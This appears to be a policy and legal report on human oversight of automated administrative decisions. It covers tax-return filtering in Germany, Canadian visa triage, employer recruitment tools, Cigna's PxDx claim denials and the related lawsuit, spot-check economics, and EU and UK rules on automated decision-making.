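In May 2025, North Rhine-Westphalia's tax administration became the first in Germany to add its own AI tool to the risk management system, and it has since extended the pilot, according to Gestaltende Steuerberatung's *Nordrhein-Westfalen weitet Pilotprojekt aus* (2026). The tool looks for patterns that mark a return as needing no check, so that the return can be processed automatically. PwC's *First federal state to use artificial intelligence in tax assessment matters* lists four pilot offices and reports that the tool was first used on ordinary employees' returns.

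This tool is meant to increase the number of passed cases, so its errors will mostly be misses. A random sample of all returns in the state would contain few that the tool had passed in its first months. To learn the tool's miss rate, the state would need a separate random sample of the returns the tool passed.

### How Canada sorts visitor visa applications

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, has sorted online visitor visa applications with software since 2018. IRCC's *AI AND AUTOMATION FOR IMMIGRATION DECISIONS* (2026), a briefing note for the minister, explains that the department began with applications from China and India and added a third model in January 2022 for all other countries. All three models work the same way.

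The sorting uses two sets of rules. *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, an article by the Canadian law firm Meurrens Law, describes them for the Chinese applications. Officers in Beijing wrote the first set from experience and statistics. Machine-learning software then produced the second set by searching past applications for combinations of characteristics that had consistently led to approval or refusal, and arranging them as a decision tree. The tree branches on questions about the applicant, and each path from top to bottom is a rule that a person can read.

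The rules sort applications into tiers. Meurrens Law describes the tiers as low, medium and high risk, while the department refers to routine and complex applications. In the lowest tier, the system automatically approves the applicant's eligibility, which includes whether the visitor has enough money and will leave Canada at the end of the stay. Officers assess eligibility in the other tiers.

An officer then handles every application, including the routine ones. The officer checks admissibility, including security and criminal records, and makes the final decision, according to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary committee. The department found that eligibility assessments of simple applications were 87% faster with the system.

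The claim that an officer always makes the final decision is true, but no officer has to assess eligibility for applications in the lowest tier. In Baum and Laux's terms, the officer is a gate for the visa, which can't be issued without the officer, and a switch for eligibility, because the automatic finding that the applicant is eligible stands unless the officer comes across a reason to reopen it.

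### The check on automatic approvals

According to the committee briefing, officers fully review "a certain percentage" of the applications that the system would otherwise approve, to make sure that the system is fair and works as intended. The department does not give the percentage or say whether it selects the applications at random, so an outsider can't tell whether the check could support an estimate of the miss rate.

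The check also uses officers' judgement as its standard. IRCC's public page *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* explains that the department tests whether the tools' results are consistent with those of full human review. That can show whether officers would have approved the same people, but not whether those people left Canada on time.

The model learned from officers' decisions too, so it could have learned their mistakes. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that a parliamentary committee examined low approval rates for study permits among French-speaking Africans in 2022 and concluded that racial bias was a factor. If visitor visa decisions had a similar bias, the model would automatically approve fewer applicants from the disadvantaged group, and officers with the same bias would see nothing wrong.

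More importantly, the check covers only applications the system has marked for approval. It can find misses, which here are visitors an officer would have refused, but it provides no information about applicants in the higher tiers, who may face longer waits and refusals they did not deserve.

### Does the tier influence the officer?

IRCC says that its tools never refuse an application or recommend a refusal, and nobody seems to dispute that literal claim. But lawyers worry that an officer who knows an application is in a high tier will look for reasons to refuse it. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that a high-risk flag makes officers more prone to automation bias. She also pointed to internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary resident application.

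The two-minute figure may be an average that includes routine applications. If half the applications were routine and took 30 seconds each, the others would average three and a half minutes. That is still very little time to read bank statements, an employer's letter and evidence of family ties.

The department's main defence appears in its Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that Canadian departments must complete for automated decision systems. *Is This Not Enough?*, a University of Toronto study by Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), reports that, according to the assessment, officers do not know the sorting rules or receive the system's analysis. If an officer can't tell which tier an application came from, the tier can't influence the decision.

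But officers can probably tell more than this suggests. According to the ministerial briefing of 2026, IRCC trains officers to understand that an application is not meant for refusal just because a tool did not approve it automatically. This training would make little sense if officers could not recognise such applications. An officer who has to assess eligibility knows that either the system did not approve it or the application was selected for checking. Since complex applications go to officers with particular expertise, officers may also be able to infer more from the mix of applications in their queue.

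The department uses another tool to find patterns in confirmed fraud cases and to identify applications for further verification. It withholds that tool's results from the officers who decide the applications. According to the briefing, this guards against officers refusing an application simply because a system flagged it.

Even current approval rates for each tier would not show whether officers follow the tier, because a low rate in the highest tier could also mean that the tier correctly predicts weak applications. Meurrens Law has posted a breakdown by tier, but it ends on 28 January 2020, two years before the department updated its models and extended them to the rest of the world. Other published figures cover all visitor visas together. IRCC's *PACP* (2023), an answer to a parliamentary committee, gives an approval rate of 70% for 2018 and 64% for 2019, and Moving2Canada (2025), a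 website for immigrants, gives 50% for January to July 2025.

An experiment could separate the two explanations. The department already sends some routine applications to officers for full review. It could mix half of them, unmarked, into a queue of complex applications and put the other half in a queue of routine ones. If officers refused more of the first half, the queue would be influencing their decisions. A second officer would have to confirm each refusal, so nobody lost a visa because of the experiment.

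The Toronto study did not test this. Das and colleagues compared the impact assessment and a technical review with 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration. Only about 5% of the posts, or roughly 160, fell into the three topic groups specifically about visitor visas. In one post, a user asked why a friend with C$1,500 for a four-hour layover had been refused a transit visa for lack of money. The posts show that applicants can't work out how the department reaches its decisions, but not whether the sorting affected any of them, because the people posting did not know their tier either.

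The study has stronger evidence on how being flagged harms applicants. The impact assessment rates the system's overall impact as moderate and its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". Yet applicants wrote about waits of 270 days and more, and about parents who might not arrive before a baby was born. The department can reverse a refusal, but it can't undo a delay that made someone miss a wedding or birth. It's unclear from the posts how much of the waiting comes from the sorting and how much from the number of applications.

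### What an outsider can verify

Neither authority lets a person find out why the software treated a case as it did. Outsiders can learn more about the German system as a whole, mainly because auditors read the files.

| | German income tax | Canadian visitor visas |
|---|---|---|
| Selection for checking | Random, as the Fiscal Code requires | Method not stated |
| Share checked | 2% of returns | "A certain percentage" of automatic approvals |
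| Method of sorting | Risk rules, plus an AI pilot in one state | Officers' rules and a decision tree |
| The rules themselves | Secret | Secret |
| Outsiders who examine files | Courts of audit, many files at once | Federal Court, one refusal at a time |

Canada has published more about its model. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) comes with a review by the National Research Council, a federal research body. Das and colleagues report that the reviewers praised the decision tree as transparent and suggested trying more complex models. They say the department kept the tree because people can understand it. But the review dates from 2018, before both the government's directive on automated decisions and the model that now sorts applications from most of the world.

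The assessment is hard to check. Only nine of its 65 questions about risk require a longer explanation, and most of the others need just a yes or no. The department answers that it has processes for testing for bias and logging officers' overrides, but many of the documents are not public, so readers largely have to trust its answers.

The words officials use can mislead outsiders as well. IRCC told New Canadian Media that its tools are "primarily rules-based" and do not make or alter decisions. But according to its own public page, some tools make decisions to approve all or part of an application, and machine learning produced some of the rules. In Baden-Württemberg, by contrast, members of parliament mistook a rule-based filter for AI. For judging oversight, what the software is called matters less than whether anyone checks a sample of the cases it passes.

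A refused applicant in Canada can ask the Federal Court to review the decision, and judges can examine whether the officer's reasons are sound. But this is a slow and expensive way to learn about a sorting system. Yameena Ansari, another lawyer who spoke to New Canadian Media, said that applicants have no formal way to challenge their tier and that their records contain no simple note of whether automated sorting played a role. Meurrens Law describes one case, *Luk v. Canada* (2024), in which the court held that using algorithms to process applications is not in itself unfair.

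Even an applicant who finds a suspicious phrase in the file may not know where it came from. Officers also use Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that displays many applications at once and lets them create their own "risk indicators". The department says Chinook is not AI and does not recommend decisions. A risk indicator in an officer's notes could therefore come from a colleague rather than the sorting system.

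### Secret rules and gaming

The Fiscal Code forbids publishing details of the risk management system if doing so could endanger the uniform and lawful collection of tax. IRCC keeps its rules internal to prevent fraud and protect security.

There is a good case for keeping some of what the filter looks for secret. Suppose a taxpayer knows that a false claim will get past the filter and save him €500. If his only risk is a 2% chance of a random check that always catches false claims, he comes out ahead on average unless the penalty is more than €24,500. If officials catch only 40% of the false claims they check, the penalty would have to exceed €62,000. Random checks at this rate help measure errors but deter very little on their own. Uncertainty about what the filter looks for probably deters more.

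A published rule would help cheats less if it relied on facts that are hard to manipulate. An applicant can borrow money for a month to reach a known bank balance, but can't easily invent a previous visa in the department's own records. IRCC has told the public that it may treat applicants as routine if it approved them to visit in the past ten years. It could probably disclose other rules of this kind without much risk.

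Secrecy doesn't stop people from trying to game the system either. The applicants in the Toronto study traded theories about how much money to show and whether a US visa would help. Das and colleagues warn that such guesses may lead people to misrepresent their circumstances, which gives officers more to verify and slows the queue for everyone. Honest applicants with unusual circumstances do worst, because they find few similar cases to learn from.

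In 2015, while the German reform was still a draft, Lutter and Kreth, two tax judges writing for the country's judges' associations, raised a constitutional objection. They argued that automatic processing under unpublished rules would shift too much power from parliament to the administration. If the administration sets a filter to ignore a certain deduction, claims for it in effect go unchecked, even if parliament has limited that deduction by law.

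Publishing the results of spot checks would meet part of this objection with little risk. A taxpayer who learns that officials overlooked errors in random cases still doesn't know which claims the filter lets through. The Rhineland-Palatinate auditors published the quota, the number of deficient reviews and the tax lost without revealing any thresholds. IRCC could likewise publish how many automatic approvals it sends for full review, how it selects them and how many of those applicants officers would have refused, without helping anyone forge an application.

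## When outputs pass through unchecked

German tax offices and Canada's immigration department say officials check some of the cases their software passes. Some organisations choose minimal oversight, with no such checks. Others drift into it while their policies still say a person reviews every case.

### Chosen or unnoticed

A deliberate decision not to have staff review these cases leaves a record of who authorised it, why, and ideally the error rate at which review would resume. If there is no such record and the organisation's policy still promises review, oversight probably became minimal without anyone noticing. This can happen in several ways, which leave different evidence.

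Staff can have more cases than they have time to check. Suppose an employer receives 10,000 applications, and three recruiters have four weeks to deal with them, or 480 working hours in total. Spending five minutes on each application would take 833 hours. If every applicant gets an answer on time, the recruiters can't have spent that long on each one. An auditor can work this out from staffing records and the number of applications.

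Spot checks can lapse, for instance when the person who runs them leaves. A monthly report of "no errors found" looks the same whether 160 checks came back clean or nobody did any, so it should also give the number of completed checks and the date of the last one.

Reviewers can also approve cases in bulk. Logs reveal this when someone decides fifty cases within a few seconds or approves files that nobody opened. Average review times can hide it. If a recruiter spends five minutes on each of the 500 highest-scoring applications and two seconds on each of the other 9,500, the average is about 17 seconds, which looks hurried but doesn't show that 95% of applicants got almost no attention. An auditor should therefore compare review times for high and low scores. Planting test cases with obvious errors gives firmer evidence, because a log can show that a reviewer opened a file but not that she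 read it.

### What the ICO found among employers

The ICO, the UK regulator, gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Its *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, describes minimal oversight that most of the organisations had not noticed. The ICO concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions, which are made without meaningful human involvement.

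Most of the employers believed their tools only supported human decisions. They generally said that hiring managers reviewed candidates' scores on a dashboard and chose by hand who went to the next stage, according to the report's chapter *Meaningful human involvement*, by the ICO. But the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. Managers approved these candidates' rejections without thinking, or did not intervene at all.

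In one case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button to reject them.

One hiring round can therefore have two degrees of oversight. An employer that tested its process by tracing a few successful candidates through it would find careful human review every time. It would find the weaker oversight only by tracing rejected candidates. The ICO's *Key findings* report that the conflict between efficiency and human involvement was most noticeable at the rejection stage.

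Employers that mistakenly thought they weren't making automated decisions had therefore not set up the safeguards the law requires for such decisions, although many had ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection.

The ICO's report does not show what share of British employers has this problem, because employers took part voluntarily and the ICO did not carry out an audit. The ICO also looked at processes rather than outcomes, so it doesn't know how many suitable applicants the tools rejected.

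The ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) reports that the regulator wrote to 16 organisations that were probably making automated decisions about candidates, and that they committed to acting on its recommendations. Employers can keep using automation if they either involve a person meaningfully in the decision about every candidate or accept that their decisions are automated and apply the safeguards. An employer that takes the second option still has minimal oversight, but it has chosen this knowingly and can at least tell applicants the truth. The ICO's advice to applicants, *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), warns that a score below a set threshold may mean rejection before a recruiter can review the application.

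Some employers seem to have made this choice already. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel professionals in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely.

### Bulk denials at Cigna

In 2023 the investigative news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), a claims system at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. The system checks claims against a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for particular illnesses. Cigna can automatically pay a claim that matches the list. If a claim doesn't match, the system marks it for denial and sends it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

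Former employees told ProPublica that these doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing fifty denials took ten seconds. According to company documents, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the same two months. If she worked 340 hours and did nothing else, she had ten seconds for each claim. Even without the reported review times, the number of denials shows that she could not have read the files.

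According to former employees, Cigna chose this arrangement. Alan Muney, a former Cigna executive who helped create PxDx, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed the claims and that manual review would have meant hiring many more medical directors. Another former official said the legal department had approved the idea. But the denial letter that ProPublica published carried a doctor's signature, and the patient who received it knew nothing about PxDx. A company can deliberately choose minimal oversight that still looks like human review to the people it affects.

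Cigna disputes this account. It called the reporting "biased and incomplete", denied that PxDx lets doctors reject claims without examining them, and said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. In a statement quoted in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025), the company added that patients are not denied care, because the review happens after treatment, and that most pay nothing extra even if Cigna denies the claim. It also said that PxDx "is not powered by AI or an algorithm".

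In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm but admitted using it to decide whether certain services are medically necessary. PxDx may well be a simple lookup list rather than AI. That would make its errors easier to trace, but a doctor who signs fifty denials in ten seconds would not be overseeing it any better.

### The lawsuit over PxDx

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors used PxDx.

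The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) rejected that argument. The judge held that the plans' plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also wrote that doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly cannot provide oversight. The word "allegedly" matters because a judge must take the plaintiffs' allegations as true at this stage of a lawsuit.

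The judge dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits. He let some plaintiffs continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members and violated California's unfair competition law. Three others could not continue, because Cigna presented evidence that it sends a special letter with every PxDx denial and had sent them none, and they had no evidence to the contrary. Patients can find it hard to show which process handled their claims, since the insurer holds the records.

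In August 2026 the parties' lawyers used the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) to ask for slightly later deadlines. By then two named plaintiffs remained, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and the court had scheduled a trial for 30 November 2027. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut. On 30 October 2026 the California plaintiffs asked to represent a class of 3 million people, according to Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026). No trial has yet tested the allegations.

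### When reviewing a case pays

Former Cigna executives defended PxDx mainly on cost. They told ProPublica that a full review leading to a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests and treatments on the list. It had been cheaper to pay small claims than to review them.

The rule behind this reasoning resembles the one for setting a threshold. Reviewing a case pays when

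chance of an error × catch rate × loss from an error > cost of the review.

In the 10,000-case example, the miss rate among the 8,000 passed cases is 0.625%. If reviewers catch 80% of the misses and each review costs $10, review pays when

0.00625 × 0.80 × loss > $10, so loss > $2,000.

The totals lead to the same conclusion. Reading all 8,000 passed cases would cost $80,000 and find 40 of the 50 misses, which works out to $2,000 per miss found. If each miss costs the office $500, the office would spend $80,000 to save $20,000.

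The office knows the miss rate only as precisely as its spot checks allow. After 160 clean checks, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3% if checkers catch 80% of misses. At that rate, review would save money whenever a miss costs more than about $530. For losses between $530 and $2,000, the office can't yet tell whether minimal oversight saves money. Random spot checks may therefore be worth their cost even when reading every case isn't worthwhile under the rule.

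### What the cost rule leaves out

The result of the rule depends on whose losses the organisation counts. A wrong denial costs the patient the price of the test, but it saves the insurer that amount unless the patient appeals. An insurer that counts only its own losses would almost never find review worthwhile. Similarly, an employer with 10,000 applicants for 100 jobs loses little by rejecting a suitable one, though the applicant may lose a great deal.

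The rule also doesn't specify what should happen to the cases nobody reviews. ProPublica describes a nerve test that Cigna used to pay for without looking at the patient's file. In 2014 the company considered adding it to the PxDx list, estimated that it would then deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial, and went ahead. Cigna didn't fully review these claims before or after the change, but the change moved the cost of errors from the insurer to patients.

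Suppose a review costs $200, reviewers catch 80% of wrong denials, and each wrong denial costs a patient $350. Review is then worth its cost only if more than 71% of the denials are wrong, so it would not be worthwhile at an error rate of 60%. But at that rate, if wrongly paying a claim also costs $350, paying every claim unread would do less harm than denying every claim unread.

Some losses are also hard to reverse. Because PxDx comes after treatment, as Cigna points out, the company can repay a bill. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* describes a lawsuit against another insurer, UnitedHealth, over software that predicts how many days of care a patient should need. The family of a 91-year-old man with a broken leg and ankle says the insurer stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days because of the software.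 A later payment can reimburse a family that paid for care, but it can't replace rehabilitation that a patient missed.

The average miss rate is a poor guide when errors are concentrated in one group. In the foreign-pension example, where 40 of the 50 misses were among 100 returns, a $10 review of those returns pays if a miss costs more than about $31. For the other 7,900 returns, it pays only if a miss costs more than roughly $9,900. An office that used the average miss rate would set the threshold at $2,000 for every return and could leave the same pensioners with wrong assessments every year.

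Finally, people may have a right to a human decision whether or not review is worthwhile. The calculation doesn't include the value of that right. An organisation can use the rule to allocate its reviewers' time after it has met such obligations, but not to decide whether to meet them.

### What totals can reveal

Without case review, an organisation can still monitor totals. Totals can reveal a breakdown, such as when a system that normally flags 2,000 cases suddenly flags none, but they are much less useful for detecting errors that leave the total unchanged. Suppose an update causes the system in the example to miss another 100 target cases and flag 100 ordinary ones instead. It still flags 2,000 cases, but its sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 70%.

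Totals can show patterns that a reviewer would miss. If a recruitment tool advances 6% of men and 3% of women, someone who reads one application at a time might never notice. The employer can use the gap to decide where to look, though it doesn't prove that any particular rejection was wrong, since the applicants may differ. The ICO expects employers to test regularly for biased outputs and suggests they consider monthly reviews. Only a few of the employers it spoke to regularly reviewed outcomes for bias.

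### Why appeals undercount errors

Organisations often point to complaints and appeals as a safeguard, and these do correct some individual cases. But a wrong refusal shows up in the appeal statistics only if the person appeals and wins:

share of wrong refusals revealed = share of wrongly refused people who appeal × share of those appeals that succeed.

Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If people appeal wrong denials at the same rate, and 80% of those appeals succeed, appeals would reveal 4% of wrong denials, and the other 96% would be missing from the statistics.

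Former Cigna employees said the company knew that many patients would rather pay a bill of a few hundred dollars than appeal. Patients who do appeal may still lose at first. Cigna refused to cover a $350 blood test for Nick van Terheyden, who is a doctor himself, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial when he appealed. An independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. If van Terheyden had stopped after the first appeal, the company's records would have shown a denial confirmed by a second doctor.

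A high success rate among appeals does not reveal the overall error rate either. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that in 2023, private insurers in Medicare Advantage, a US programme mainly for older people, denied 3.2 million requests to approve care in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. The overall error rate would be around 80% if the denials nobody appealed were just as likely to be wrong, but only around 10%, the share of all denials overturned on appeal, if none of them were wrong.

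This is verification bias again, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Some successful appeals may also rest on documents the insurer did not have at first. The "90% error rate" that social media posts attribute to UnitedHealth's software has the same weakness. The lawsuit alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, so those who did may be very unusual.

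People also differ in how readily they appeal. If a system wrongly refuses 100 people in each of two groups, and 20 people in the first group appeal but only 2 in the second, the office might conclude that the second group has few problems. Its members may just lack the time, legal help or fluency in the language to appeal.

Nobody appeals against a wrong approval, so an office that approved every application would receive no appeals. Appeals are still worth reading closely, since a single one can expose a fault that affects many other people. But to estimate how common errors are, an office has to randomly sample both its approvals and the refusals nobody appealed.

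### The case for leaving some outputs unchecked

For some tasks, having a person check every output would waste time. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), part of the state's policy on responsible AI use, generally requires a responsible person to confirm that an output is correct and suitable before release. For repetitive processes, however, it says that "sampling may constitute sufficient human review". Its example is optical character recognition, which turns scanned pages into text.

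Most pages in such a batch pass through unchecked, so the arrangement is close to minimal oversight, but the sample can show how often the software is wrong. Suppose an office scans 100,000 pages for a searchable archive and checks 1,000 at random. It finds errors on 3 of them, an error rate of 0.3%, with a 95% interval from about 0.06% to 0.9%. If checking a page costs 50 cents and catches 95% of errors, checking every page pays only if an error costs more than about $175. At the upper end of the interval, the threshold is still about $60. An error in an archive may cost only a few dollars to correct, since the original page is still available.

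Text recognition is well suited to sampling because almost anyone can compare a page with its transcription and see whether the transcription is right. The staff time saved could go to cases where human judgement makes more difference. If staff had to check every page, they might also start approving pages in bulk, and the office would then have minimal oversight and no measured error rate.

### The case against

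Oregon's document does not say how large the sample should be, whether staff must choose it at random or what error rate should stop the batch. An official could therefore check the first ten pages of a 100,000-page batch and approve the rest. The document also asks the reviewer to be able to say honestly, "If this is wrong, it's on me". Someone who has checked 1% of a batch can take responsibility for the method, but can't confirm that every page is correct. The document does require a more detailed plan for higher-risk uses, and lets agencies decide whether they need to log reviews and audit the log.

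Mistakes that seem minor and reversible may become serious or hard to undo. If an agency later uses the archive's text to calculate pensions, a misread digit could reduce someone's income. The agency could still correct the error, but only if someone noticed it. Software can also repeat one mistake across thousands of documents, so a small loss per case can add up to a large one.

Cigna similarly describes PxDx as a simple process for common and relatively low-cost treatments, and former executives point out that patients can appeal. But unlike an archive, which is left with the typing errors it doesn't check for, an insurer saves money on every wrong denial that nobody challenges. Cigna's replies to ProPublica and its statement to Hilton's news site give no error rate from a random sample of denials. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether the denials are well-measured decisions that need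 little review or errors that patients are paying for.

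## What the law requires when only some cases are reviewed

Cigna's patients could sue because their insurance plans promised that a doctor would decide. Most people whose cases a computer passes have no such contract and depend on general laws about automated decisions and AI. The two relevant legal questions are whether a person was involved in deciding a particular case and whether people effectively oversee the system as a whole.

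The answers can differ. Suppose the tax office in the 10,000-case example has inspectors read 160 of the 8,000 passed returns before the assessments go out. They measure the miss rate and can stop the system if the rate rises. People may well be overseeing this system effectively, but nobody took part in the decisions on the other 7,840 returns.

Baum and Laux connect the two questions to two EU laws. As worded, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) concerns whether a human took part in the decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act concerns whether a human was an effective overseer. They argue that a well-prepared overseer who takes no part in individual decisions may protect people better than someone who approves every case without thinking.

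### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, treats this as a ban in principle, which applies even if the person never objects.

There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate the decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

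Germany's Fiscal Code, which requires random checks under section 88(5), also lets tax offices issue assessments entirely by computer when nothing calls for an official to handle the case. An assessment that no official has read is solely automated, but it can still be lawful because national law allows it.

An employer would usually find it harder to justify automatically rejecting low-scoring applicants. It would have to either show that automation was necessary for a contract, even though recruiters could have read the applications, or rely on consent, which applicants may feel unable to refuse.

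The conditions are stricter for health data and other sensitive information. An organisation relying on one of the exceptions still needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, along with suitable safeguards. A screening programme that sent all-clear letters for scans nobody had read would probably have to meet these conditions, however low its miss rate.

### The SCHUFA judgment

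In December 2023 the Court of Justice decided case C-634/21, about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined its method, but kept the details secret. It argued that it made no decisions, because lenders did.

The court disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

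The judges also wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could ask the bank for an explanation that the bank didn't have, while SCHUFA, which had the information, would not have to provide it.

The SCHUFA reasoning can also apply to a sorting score when a person formally signs off the outcome. Suppose an employer receives 10,000 applications, and a recruiter reads the 500 with the highest scores and rejects the other 9,500 with a few clicks. The score effectively determined those 9,500 rejections, so a court could treat it as the decision even though the recruiter formally made them. If the computer sends the rejections itself, they are solely automated even without the SCHUFA reasoning.

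In the 10,000-case example, reviewers clear 1,640 of the 2,000 flagged tax returns, so the flag does little to determine the outcome.

The court did not set a percentage at which reliance on a score becomes too strong, and agreement rates can mislead. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. Like an override rate, that figure means little unless the auditors also know how often the system was right.

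It is less clear whether flagging can itself be a decision under Article 22. A flag that adds two minutes to the processing of a tax return has no significant effect, but one that delays a wedding by seventy days might. SCHUFA doesn't settle this, because the score in that case affected whether people got a loan, not how long they waited. SCHUFA also involved two separate companies. When one organisation both calculates the score and makes the decision, the gap in legal protection that worried the judges is smaller, though their reasoning about strong reliance on the score would probably still apply.

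### The UK's Articles 22A to 22D

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU. According to Rijo's *Data (Use and Access) Act* (2026), a 2025 law has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, from 5 February 2026. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) notes that the new rules do not apply to earlier decisions.

Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Article 22B restricts such decisions when they use health data or other sensitive information. For all significant decisions of this kind, Article 22C requires the organisation to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

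A UK employer may reject applicants automatically if it has a lawful basis for using their data, provides the required safeguards and does not use sensitive data. If an organisation is found to have made a decision with nobody involved, this often means that it owes the person additional safeguards, rather than that the decision was unlawful. Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026) notes that the EU has not relaxed its rules in the same way.

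A hospital has less freedom to make such decisions with health data. It needs either the patient's explicit consent or a substantial public interest. Without consent, the decision must also be necessary for a contract with the patient, or be required or authorised by law.

### Do spot checks count as involvement?

The ICO, the UK regulator, published draft guidance on the new rules on 31 March 2026. One chapter, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), lists what meaningful involvement requires. The reviewer should assess the decision in time to affect it, have the authority to change it, understand the system's limits and consider the relevant data. The ICO wants this for every decision about a person.

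The draft adds that "ad hoc spot-checking isn't sufficient", because some decisions would go unchecked. In *Automated decision-making*, an article from the law firm Burges Salmon, Leiu (2026) takes this to mean that a person must assess every decision.

The ICO's reason for ruling out "ad hoc" checks applies equally to a planned random sample, because a return outside the sample gets no human involvement, however carefully the office drew the sample. Leiu's reading therefore seems right, even though the ICO ruled out only ad hoc checks.

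The ICO also expects a person to be involved before the organisation applies the decision, while the reviewer can still change it. If the tax office checks 160 passed returns overnight before sending out the assessments, those 160 can qualify as having human involvement. If it draws the sample a month later, none of the 8,000 do, although the sample may be just as good for estimating the miss rate.

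In another chapter of the draft, *What is ADM?* (2026), the ICO also gives an example in which the sorting itself is the decision. A hospital's system sorts incoming patients by urgency. The ICO considers this an automated decision if no one is meaningfully involved, even though the system doesn't refuse anyone treatment. A doctor who later examines each patient carefully would not change how long the patient had already waited.

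By contrast, if a system simply applies a rule that a person set in advance, the ICO does not treat the result as the system's decision. Its example is a shop that accepts only certain payment cards. A rule that sends every tax return with a foreign pension to an officer may qualify, but a score that predicts whether the taxpayer has made an error probably doesn't.

Many organisations may not know whether their decisions count as automated under the law. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, reports that only 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data said they used automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO attributes this low figure partly to systems that keep some human involvement, but its own research on recruitment suggests that in some of these systems the involvement is not meaningful. In a separate survey, 84% of organisations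 that had adopted AI said they checked its outputs, but the ICO does not report what share of outputs they checked.

### The status of the draft

The ICO's guidance was apparently not final by mid-November 2026. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* (2026) reported in August that the final version was due that summer. But *AdTech 3.0* (2026), an ICO report on online advertising published on 13 November, lists "forthcoming AI and ADM guidance products" among the ICO's next steps. The previous guidance remains available until the ICO finalises the new version.

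The sentence on spot checks could therefore still change, but the ICO did not seem to be softening its general approach. According to Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising* (2026), the November report repeats that some human involvement doesn't necessarily take a decision outside the rules, and that meaningful oversight requires more than reviewing results afterwards.

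The ICO must also prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which Mondaq does not expect to take effect until 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account where relevant, so it will carry more weight than the guidance. Until then, a British organisation would take a considerable risk by treating spot-checked systems as involving people in every decision.

### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

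Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. It requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, override its outputs and stop it.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor how the system works and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk.

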